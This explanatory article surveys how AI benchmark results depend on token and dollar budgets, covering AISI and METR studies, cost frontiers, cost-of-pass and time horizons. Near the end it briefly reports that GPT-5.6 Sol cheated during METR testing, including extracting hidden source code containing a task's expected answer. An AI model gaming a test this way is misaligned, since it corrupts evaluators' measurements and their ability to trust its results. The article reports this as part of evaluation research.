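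Longer tasks followed the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (by Folkerts and colleagues) tested seven models on two simulated networks, where each step depends on earlier ones. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget and did not flatten in these tests. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Newer models also did better at the same budget, in a comparison of models dating from August 2024 to February 2026. However, the curve for Mythos Preview on one of the same networks was flat, which shows that the rise ends once a model nears the end of the task.

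### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI offers an explanation for these steady gains in *More compute, more capability*. It compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own security puzzles. In both sets, the relation was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

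A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, it argues that a task requires some minimum number of tokens and that wasteful runs can't explain the whole pattern.

This relation can produce a smooth curve even if each task has a sharp threshold. For example, if ten tasks take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and a model needs 50,000 tokens for each minute of human work, then a budget of 50,000 tokens is enough for the shortest task. Each doubling of the budget lets the model solve one more task, until it solves all ten at 25.6 million tokens. Its score rises by 10 percentage points per doubling, which is a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

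If all ten tasks instead took a person one hour, the same model would score 0% with any budget below 3 million tokens and 100% above it. The steepness of a capability curve therefore depends partly on the mix of task lengths the benchmark's designers chose, and two benchmarks that differ only in that mix can give the same model very different slopes.

A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Estimates of a model's time horizon, the longest task it can manage, are therefore especially sensitive to the budget.

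In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objects to calling all of this inference scaling, because people also do more work on bigger tasks. If a model's cost stays at a constant fraction of the human cost, it will naturally cost more on longer tasks. Inference scaling, by contrast, means paying for much more computation on the same task to get a success. An average over a whole benchmark combines the two effects, so evaluators who want to separate them need to publish results for each task.

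The power law is less firmly established than the curves. AISI has tested it only in software and security, the scatter around the trend is large, and the institute listed the full analysis as forthcoming. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved, many of which are probably long. If the long tasks that agents did solve took unusually little compute for their length, the true exponent is higher. Estimates of human time are also rough. For example, AISI has put The Last Ones at both 14 and about 20 hours.

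AISI also illustrates the relation with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures seem to rise too fast, since an exponent of 1 would give only a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour. They are best read as very rough orders of magnitude.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher capability curve for several reasons. Suppose an old model solves task A in two runs out of five, using 4 million tokens each time, and never solves task B. Its successor solves A in all five runs, using 2 million tokens each time, and solves B in three. McFadyen and colleagues would say the successor has greater *reliability* and *efficiency* on task A, and greater *reach* because it can solve B.

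They defined reach as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs, so that a single lucky success would not count. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needed. They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date. The table uses their estimates to show how much each measure differs between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

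| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

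McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks.

Efficiency still matters more than that ranking suggests. Using a quarter of the tokens on security puzzles is a large improvement. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so comparing token use across all solved tasks can understate the savings. The researchers checked this by keeping only tasks that every model could solve, and found similar savings on the four benchmarks. When a test caps tokens, greater efficiency can also appear as greater reach. If an old model needs 12 million tokens for a task and its successor needs 8 million, a test capped at 10 million tokens counts the task as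 newly solved.

AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

AISI also argues that newer models gain more from extra compute, so a fixed budget increasingly understates their capabilities. The evidence varies by benchmark. McFadyen's team measured how steeply each model's curve rose from when its score first passed 5% to when the curve flattened or reached the cap. Newer models had clearly steeper curves on the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the other three benchmarks in this analysis showed little or no relation between how new a model was and how steep its curve was.

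MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend in the gain per token. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) Newer models scored higher at the same budget and could use larger budgets, but performance still flattened eventually in every release period. Reaching the same performance with a tenth of the training compute required about 25 times as much inference compute. Both sets of results support testing newer models at larger budgets. Newer models also gain more from each extra token on some kinds of task, but this isn't yet a general rule.

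### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them in one long run (*serial* compute) or in ten runs of a million each (*parallel* compute). If a task needs 3 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail. But if it needs 200,000 tokens and each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A single long run can also try again, but it may stay stuck on its first idea.

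McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full cap. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it, and set a pass mark for HealthBench so they could treat it the same way.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
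| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Fresh attempts helped most with questions that a model can answer without tools. In the other three benchmarks, the model works in a software environment and builds on what it has already done, so each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models also tended to gain less from fresh attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

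The HealthBench gain is probably too large. An AI model marked the answers, and its marks differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. Because a task counts as solved if any run passes, a mark that is too high can add a solved task even when other runs are marked too low. McFadyen's team argues that the errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but that would apply to an average, not to this measure. For example, if the pass mark is 0.38, an answer that deserves 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time with errors of this size. At least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The real inflation should be smaller than in this example because the errors tended to cluster on particular questions.

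### How realistic the protocol is

Few users can immediately tell a model whether its answer is right. Such feedback also lets a model find answers by elimination. If each guess has a 5% chance of being correct, a model with feedback has a 49% chance of finding the right answer within 13 guesses. McFadyen's team removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to limit such guessing. Even so, repeated submissions raised the success rate on that benchmark by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

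Most of the gain from larger budgets remains when the model isn't told that its answers are wrong. On FrontierMath, the gain beyond the typical budget was 11.4 points without this feedback and 11.9 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it, so roughly half of that gain depended on feedback.

The scoring rule is generous even without feedback. A run earns credit if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Someone relying on the model would normally get only its final answer. A curve also can never fall under this rule, so the curve can't show when longer work makes a model's answers worse.

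McFadyen and colleagues tried scoring only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most sharply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The main findings about serial and parallel compute stayed the same. In a small pilot, having another AI model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

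Best-so-far scoring fairly describes what people can get from a model when they can check each attempt. A programmer can test each version of a program and keep the best one, and an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. A patient who asks for medical advice can't check the answers this way, so the last answer is a better guide to what the patient would get.

### When a flat curve is not a limit

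A curve can also flatten because of the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold throughout and warn that a different one might have produced further gains. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how large the scaffold's effect can be.

The way the runs ended makes this a serious possibility. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks stopped because the model kept repeating its answer. On HealthBench, none of these runs used all 10 million tokens, so the flat curve shows that the models soon ran out of new answers under this protocol, not what 10 million tokens of productive work would achieve. On TerminalBench, the exception, 34% of runs exhausted the budget, so its failures are more often censored observations in the original sense.

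Pass/fail scoring can also hide improvement. If a task asks for a program that runs twice as fast as the original, a model might manage this after a million tokens and then use another 9 million to make the program ten times as fast, but its score would stay at 100%. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored existing runs from eight agent benchmarks and concluded that much of their apparent saturation comes from pass/fail scoring. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests discard. Graded scores would show whether a model is still improving when its pass/fail curve is flat.

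Readers often can't check any of this in published results. McFadyen's team looked at 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, including developers' model documentation and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget and 46% didn't state how many submissions each run allowed.

### Larger budgets and other resources

Models already use far more than 100 million tokens on some newer tests. AISI notes that a model used up to a billion on MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Edison Scientific tested 13 models on BixBench3, whose 20 tasks each require the data analysis for an entire biology study. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and 102 million tokens, slightly more than the largest cap in McFadyen's experiment. The longest used 1.07 billion, and the best model's average score was only 0.48 out of 1.

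A capability curve can also plot scores against something other than tokens. Induction Labs published FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks, in October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, explains that an agent gets a 12-hour session on an ordinary computer and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training compute and data. The agent builds a model, which Induction Labs then tests on examples the agent hasn't seen.

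Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with $10 and 58.8 with $200. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds a score of 52.4 with $50. The model's score therefore rose by about 10 points per tenfold increase in spending over both intervals, with no sign of flattening. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best openly available model, rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. A human researcher scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200, so Opus 5.5 with $200 beat the human's $10 score but not the $200 score.

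FrontierML measures how well an agent invests money, not how much it gains from thinking for longer. An agent could do well by choosing good training data early and spending its money on a single large training run, while using few tokens itself.

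## Comparing models by cost

On FrontierML, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro with $10 and again with $200, so the budget made no difference to which model came first. That isn't always the case. Suppose the scores of two invented models depend as follows on x, the number of dollars they may spend:

A(x) = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(x)

B(x) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(x)

| Spending | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
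|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Model A leads below $100 and Model B above it. An evaluator can reduce each model's curve to one number in several ways, and which model ranks first depends on the method.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Most published results give scores at a single budget. Model A leads by 10 points at $10, and Model B does at $1,000. A single budget is enough to compare two models if their scores barely change with budget, if one model leads at every budget, or if the reader has about as much to spend as the tester did. Otherwise, the reader may choose the wrong model. Testers sometimes set a low budget to keep a test from saturating, which favours models like A that score well on little money.

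Another option is to raise the budget until the score stops improving much, and report the score at that plateau. This works well for a model that levels off, but models A and B each gain as much between $10 and $100 as between $100 and $1,000. Their results therefore depend on how small a gain the evaluator chooses as the stopping threshold. At a budget of x dollars, one more dollar adds about 4.34/x points for A and 8.69/x for B. If the evaluator stops when another dollar adds less than one point, A leads with a score of 46 at $4.34, against 39 for B at $8.69. Lowering the threshold to a hundredth of a point puts B ahead, with 79 at $869 against 66 for A at $434.

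For a job with a clear pass mark, the cost of reaching a fixed score is more useful. Reaching 50 costs $10 with A and $32 with B, while reaching 70 costs $1,000 with A and $316 with B, so the cheaper model depends on the target. The choice of target wouldn't matter if a new model did everything its predecessor could at a fifth of the price, because the cost ratio would be the same for every target. The measure also gives no finite number for a model that can't reach the target, and a low target hides new abilities. The cost of reaching 50 doesn't show that B can reach 100 for $10,000, when A would need $1 million.

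Evaluators can also report the returns to extra spending, which are 10 points per tenfold increase for A and 20 for B. This helps them decide whether a larger budget is worth testing. It is not enough for choosing a model because it omits the starting score. A model that rises from 5 to 25 has the same returns as one that rises from 60 to 80 for the same increase in spending. The rate also cannot continue near the top of the scale, where B runs out of points to gain.

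The last option is to put a money value on the score and subtract the cost. If each point is worth $1, it pays to keep spending until another dollar buys less than one point. Model A then yields a net value of about $42 and model B about $30. If each point is worth $100, A yields $6,204 and B $7,009. B becomes the better buy once a point is worth more than about $16. The best budgets in these two cases match the stopping points in the plateau example, so an evaluator who picks such a plateau rule also sets a price for a point, perhaps without realising it.

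*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies this idea with separate prices for a mistake, a delay and a refusal to answer. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per question and gets 10% wrong, while another costs 50 cents and gets 5% wrong. If a mistake costs $5, the cheap model's total is 51 cents per question and the expensive one's is 75 cents. If a mistake costs $20, the totals are $2.01 and $1.50. The method picks a single best model for each set of prices, but a public leaderboard has readers whose prices differ, so it needs to show more than one net score.

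### The cost frontier

The *cost frontier* is the best performance any model achieves at each cost. With only Models A and B on the market, it follows A's curve up to $100 and B's curve after that. A third model that scored 45 for $50 would fall below the frontier, because A scores 50 for $10.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for judging agents by cost as well as accuracy. It re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. The elaborate agents debugged their code, explored alternatives or "reflected" on failures before trying again. One of the simpler methods, called warming, asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time.

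The best of the three elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor's team concluded that researchers can't identify progress in agent design from accuracy alone, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. They acknowledged that the elaborate methods might still help on problems harder than those in HumanEval.

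A later, larger study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the cost-accuracy frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Newer models may use extra effort better, but a high price was a poor indicator of quality in 2025.

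Kapoor's team drew straight lines between the models on the frontier because a buyer can split tasks between two models at random. If the only known results were a score of 50 for $10 (Model A) and 80 for $1,000 (Model B), sending half the tasks to each would score 65 for an average of $505. But Model B alone would score 74 with a $505 budget. A frontier based on one run per model can therefore understate what those models can do at other budgets.

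Many published frontiers have this weakness. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, puts GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 on its frontier. Every model ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which the paper warns can strongly affect costs and therefore the frontier. The effect can be large. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings in September, the model's scores on the company's Intelligence Index ranged from 58 to 66, with an elevenfold difference in output tokens. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost from $2.72 to $3.76 per task. A chart showing only the maximum setting would make the model look much less economical than it can be.

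Frontiers can also jump suddenly. Willison describes a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 on the same index for about 3 cents per task. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and those that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. A buyer who needs a score of 50 would gain little by paying slightly more than 3 cents.

### What a perfect selector could achieve

A buyer can use different models for different questions. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much better a system could do if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The paper uses results from 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with each model answering every question ten times. The calculation assumes a perfect selector, with access to every model's chance of success on every question.

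On average, the top model on each benchmark scored 82.4% and the selector scored 88.8%. The selector could instead match the top model's accuracy for 85% less money, mostly because cheap models can handle many of the questions. Fowler and colleagues report a 54% cut in errors, which is the average of the percentage cuts on the 16 benchmarks. That average includes an 80% cut on an easy Python test, where accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, and a 14% cut on Terminal-Bench, where it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%. The average error rate fell by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%.

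These figures are upper bounds because no real system can always predict which model will be right. Suppose that on a ten-question test, one model answers questions 1 to 6 correctly and another answers questions 4 to 9. Each scores 60%, and a perfect selector scores 90%. A system that chooses at random scores 60% on average. One that picks the right model three times out of four on the six questions that only one model answers correctly scores 75%, which achieves half the possible gain over using either model alone.

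Chance can make the bound too high as well. If 21 models each have exactly a 50% chance on a question and each gives ten answers, the luckiest will get about eight right, and a naive calculation would put the selector's success rate at nearly 80%. Fowler's team corrected for this, which made little difference on average but lowered the selector's score on BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%. They acknowledge that the correction is uncertain because each model gave only ten answers.

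The paper's title claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That number comes from a much more generous procedure, which runs every model ten times and counts a question as solved if any of the 210 answers is correct. It assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. Average accuracy rises to 95.2%, but the cost rises from $0.17 to $9.34 per question, about 55 times as much. The abstract presents the paper's gains as comparisons at matched cost, but the costs in this comparison are not matched. Fowler and colleagues think smarter methods could achieve the same gains for much less.

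The perfect judge matters even more than the cost, because it also counts lucky guesses as correct. The procedure scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, but the usual version of that test offers four options per question, so 210 blind guesses at each question would almost certainly include the right answer.

### The cost of a correct answer

Cost and reliability can also go into one number. *Cost-of-pass*, which Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, introduced, is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

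cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds.

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, it takes five attempts on average to get a correct answer, so the cost-of-pass is 50 cents. A model that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 33 cents, so it is cheaper per correct answer despite the higher price per attempt. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

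The cheapest model varies a lot with the task. For adding two-digit numbers, Erol and colleagues put the small model Llama-3.1-8B at $0.00005 per correct answer and OpenAI's o1 at $0.019, about 400 times as much. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the Llama model cost more, at $15.33 compared with $2.85 for o1. These figures stay finite because the researchers assumed a human expert would take over any problem the expert could solve more cheaply. They also found that common ways of buying extra accuracy, such as taking a majority vote over several answers, rarely justified their cost.

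The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a correct answer. Both assumptions favour cheap, unreliable attempts. Suppose Model A's scores are its chances of solving one particular task. A $1 attempt succeeds 40% of the time, for a cost-of-pass of $2.50, and a $10 attempt succeeds 50% of the time, for $20, so retrying the $1 attempt looks far better. But if checking each answer takes $40 of someone's time, the total rises to $102.50 with $1 attempts and $100 with $10 attempts.

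Averages over a benchmark can mislead here too. If a model costs $1 per attempt, always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its overall success rate implies a cost-of-pass of $2. But it solves each task in the first half for $1 and can't solve the others at any price. Erol's team avoided this error by calculating the cost separately for each task.

### Tokens, dollars, operations or time

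These comparisons need a unit of cost, and the obvious candidates can rank the same models differently. An advantage of tokens is that the count for a finished run never changes. But developers split text into tokens differently, so the same document may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. In the 2025 leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they used dollars.

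Likewise, Claude Fable 5.1 matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on both score and output tokens at one effort setting or another, but its two highest settings cost $2.72 and $3.76 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5.

Cost in dollars shows what a buyer pays, but it changes whenever prices do. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. Temporary discounts can reverse a comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Gemini 4 Neon at $6.44 per task and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at $7.76. The Carbon figure uses standard prices, but Google was selling Carbon at half price until 30 November. If the discount applied to every kind of token, Carbon cost about $3.88 per task that month, less than Neon.

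*Caching* complicates prices further. An agent sends its growing record of work back to the model at every turn, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of reading cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis estimated that the cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. At the old price, each task would have cost $5.16 instead of $3.76.

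The share of text that comes from the cache can vary between runs. For its coding tests, Artificial Analysis therefore combines token counts with live measurements of each model's typical cache use, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. It uses the per-token prices that developers pay, so costs may be quite different for people on monthly subscriptions.

Hardware operations would be the best unit for studying efficiency, because they don't depend on discounts or profit margins. Outsiders can estimate them for models with published designs, but the leading closed developers don't disclose their models' sizes or the hardware they run on. Operations are also a poor guide to price. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Mistral promoted its models in 2024 with a chart of active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost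 about as much to run as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Providers may also replace the model behind a name, or serve a compressed version, without telling customers.

Models also differ in how long they take. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported times from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task among leading models. These figures include only text generation time, whereas the company's coding tests also count the time that tools take to run. A model can generate more tokens and still finish sooner. Neon wrote about 15% more than Carbon but finished in 21 minutes instead of 36, because it produced text almost twice as fast. Speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. For the 2025 leaderboard, Kapoor's team ran so many tests in parallel that providers' rate limits could slow them down, so the team considered its timing data unrepresentative of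 ordinary use.

The right unit for comparing models depends on the purpose. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues recommended that researchers who want to know why a model improved measure compute, and that people choosing a product compare dollar costs. They also asked evaluators to publish input and output token counts, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. The examples from 2026 suggest that evaluators should also report cached tokens and the effort setting.

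### How much progress came from higher spending

Reporting only record scores can hide an increase in the cost of reaching them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with a best result of 32% for its predecessor, o1. The chart of these results used a logarithmic cost axis, so the largest o3 run appeared only a few steps from the smallest o1 run, despite using over 1,000 times as much compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the largest o3 run at about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person could solve for about $3.

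No o3 run on the chart had the same cost as an o1 run, so the chart couldn't show directly how much better o3 was for the same money. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. The logarithmic cost axis also makes steady gains look better than they are, because a straight line on it means that each equal gain multiplies the cost. To demonstrate real progress, a developer would need to test the old and new models at overlapping budgets and show that the new curve is higher, steeper or slower to flatten.

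Costs at first fell faster than the fourfold a year that analysts had expected, a rate at which a 1,000-fold drop would have taken five years. By June 2025, OpenAI's newer models could match the scores of o1-preview, released the previous September, for about a fiftieth of the cost, based on results with overlapping budgets. Most of the visible progress was still in lowering costs, with little clear evidence that the limit on scores had risen.

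Gundlach's team measured the effect of spending across many more models. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the token prices at the time. They then estimated how fast scores rose from April 2024 to November 2025, first without regard to cost and then with cost held constant.

Gundlach and colleagues' main sample for GPQA Diamond contained 53 results that were on the cost frontier when they appeared. Scores rose by 1.30 logits a year overall, but by 0.68 with cost held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress on this benchmark was associated with higher spending. In the same kind of sample, holding cost constant slowed progress by only about 15% on the mathematics test AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues report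 lower figures of 14% and 12%, which they calculate by comparing the record-setting models with the cost-adjusted sample.

These are associations, and the expensive models may have been better for other reasons. The result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant did not change the trend. But seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time reliably, especially if cost rose over time.

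The study also found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can happen at once. Suppose Model B holds the record with a score of 60, which costs $100, and a score of 80 would cost $1,000. If prices fall fivefold over the year, a score of 80 will cost $200. A model that sets the new record at 80 will then cost twice as much to run as Model B did, even though every score has become much cheaper to reach. The price decline is uncertain for SWE-bench Verified, where the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

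### Gemini 4 Neon and Claude as coding agents

Cost can add a lot of information to a ranking, as a November 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis shows. It tested coding agents on 322 tasks, which included changes to real software projects, command-line work and questions about existing code.

| Agent software and model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
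| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

The one-point difference in scores is too small to separate the agents, but Neon cost 46% less per task than Opus 5.5 and 56% less than Fable 5.2. Since the scores are so close, dividing the costs by the success rates would hardly change the comparison.

The models ran in different software, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the savings may come partly from the software. The methodology page describes each row in the public results as an agent variant, not a model. The table also has only one effort setting per model. Neon and Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh" and Opus 5.5 at "max". A lower setting might have cut either Claude model's cost with little loss of accuracy, as it did for Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. A tester would need to run all three models in the same software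 at several settings to find out how much of the cost gap comes from the models themselves.

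## Comparing models with human time and spending

The prices of Gemini 4 Neon and the two Claude models show which coding agent is cheapest, but not whether any of them costs less than a programmer. To find that out, evaluators have to measure people on the same tasks. Human effort is also easier for readers to understand than 5 points on a capability index, because almost everyone can picture an afternoon's work.

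METR gives another reason. If an agent could match two hours of human work on any task, evaluators could predict its result on a new task just from how long the task takes a person.

### From human timings to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*. It is how long humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time.

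METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

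An agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for cheating, checks that the agent had enough tokens, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b sets the slope of the curve. The formula resembles the two-parameter model from item response theory, except that human time replaces an estimated difficulty and the slope varies by agent instead of by question.

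The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

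A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every 2-hour task. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in 2 hours.

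### The trend since 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that typically take humans about 50 minutes. The length of tasks that the best models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. With these changes, the number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, and some models' time horizons changed a lot.

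| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Most of this difference came from changing the tasks. METR also switched to new testing software, which it found had a relatively small effect.

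The new suite also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model could do most of the others. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

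Cheating also made the measurements harder. METR (2026) began testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its usual scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

The next major update came on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds a second measure of capability, MCI, which comes from its own statistical model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical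 arguments.

Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing about tenfold a year. That is faster than the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023 but slower than the 89 days it found for models since 2024, so it is weak evidence of either an acceleration or a slowdown.

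### How far the human units can be trusted

Human timings are expensive, and they get more expensive as models improve. Paying three people $150 an hour each to spend a 40-hour week on one task costs $18,000. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. The human times are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

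*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how errors in the task timings would affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people, in the same direction on every task, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the task times by the same number multiplies all the horizons by that number, so their growth rate stays the same.

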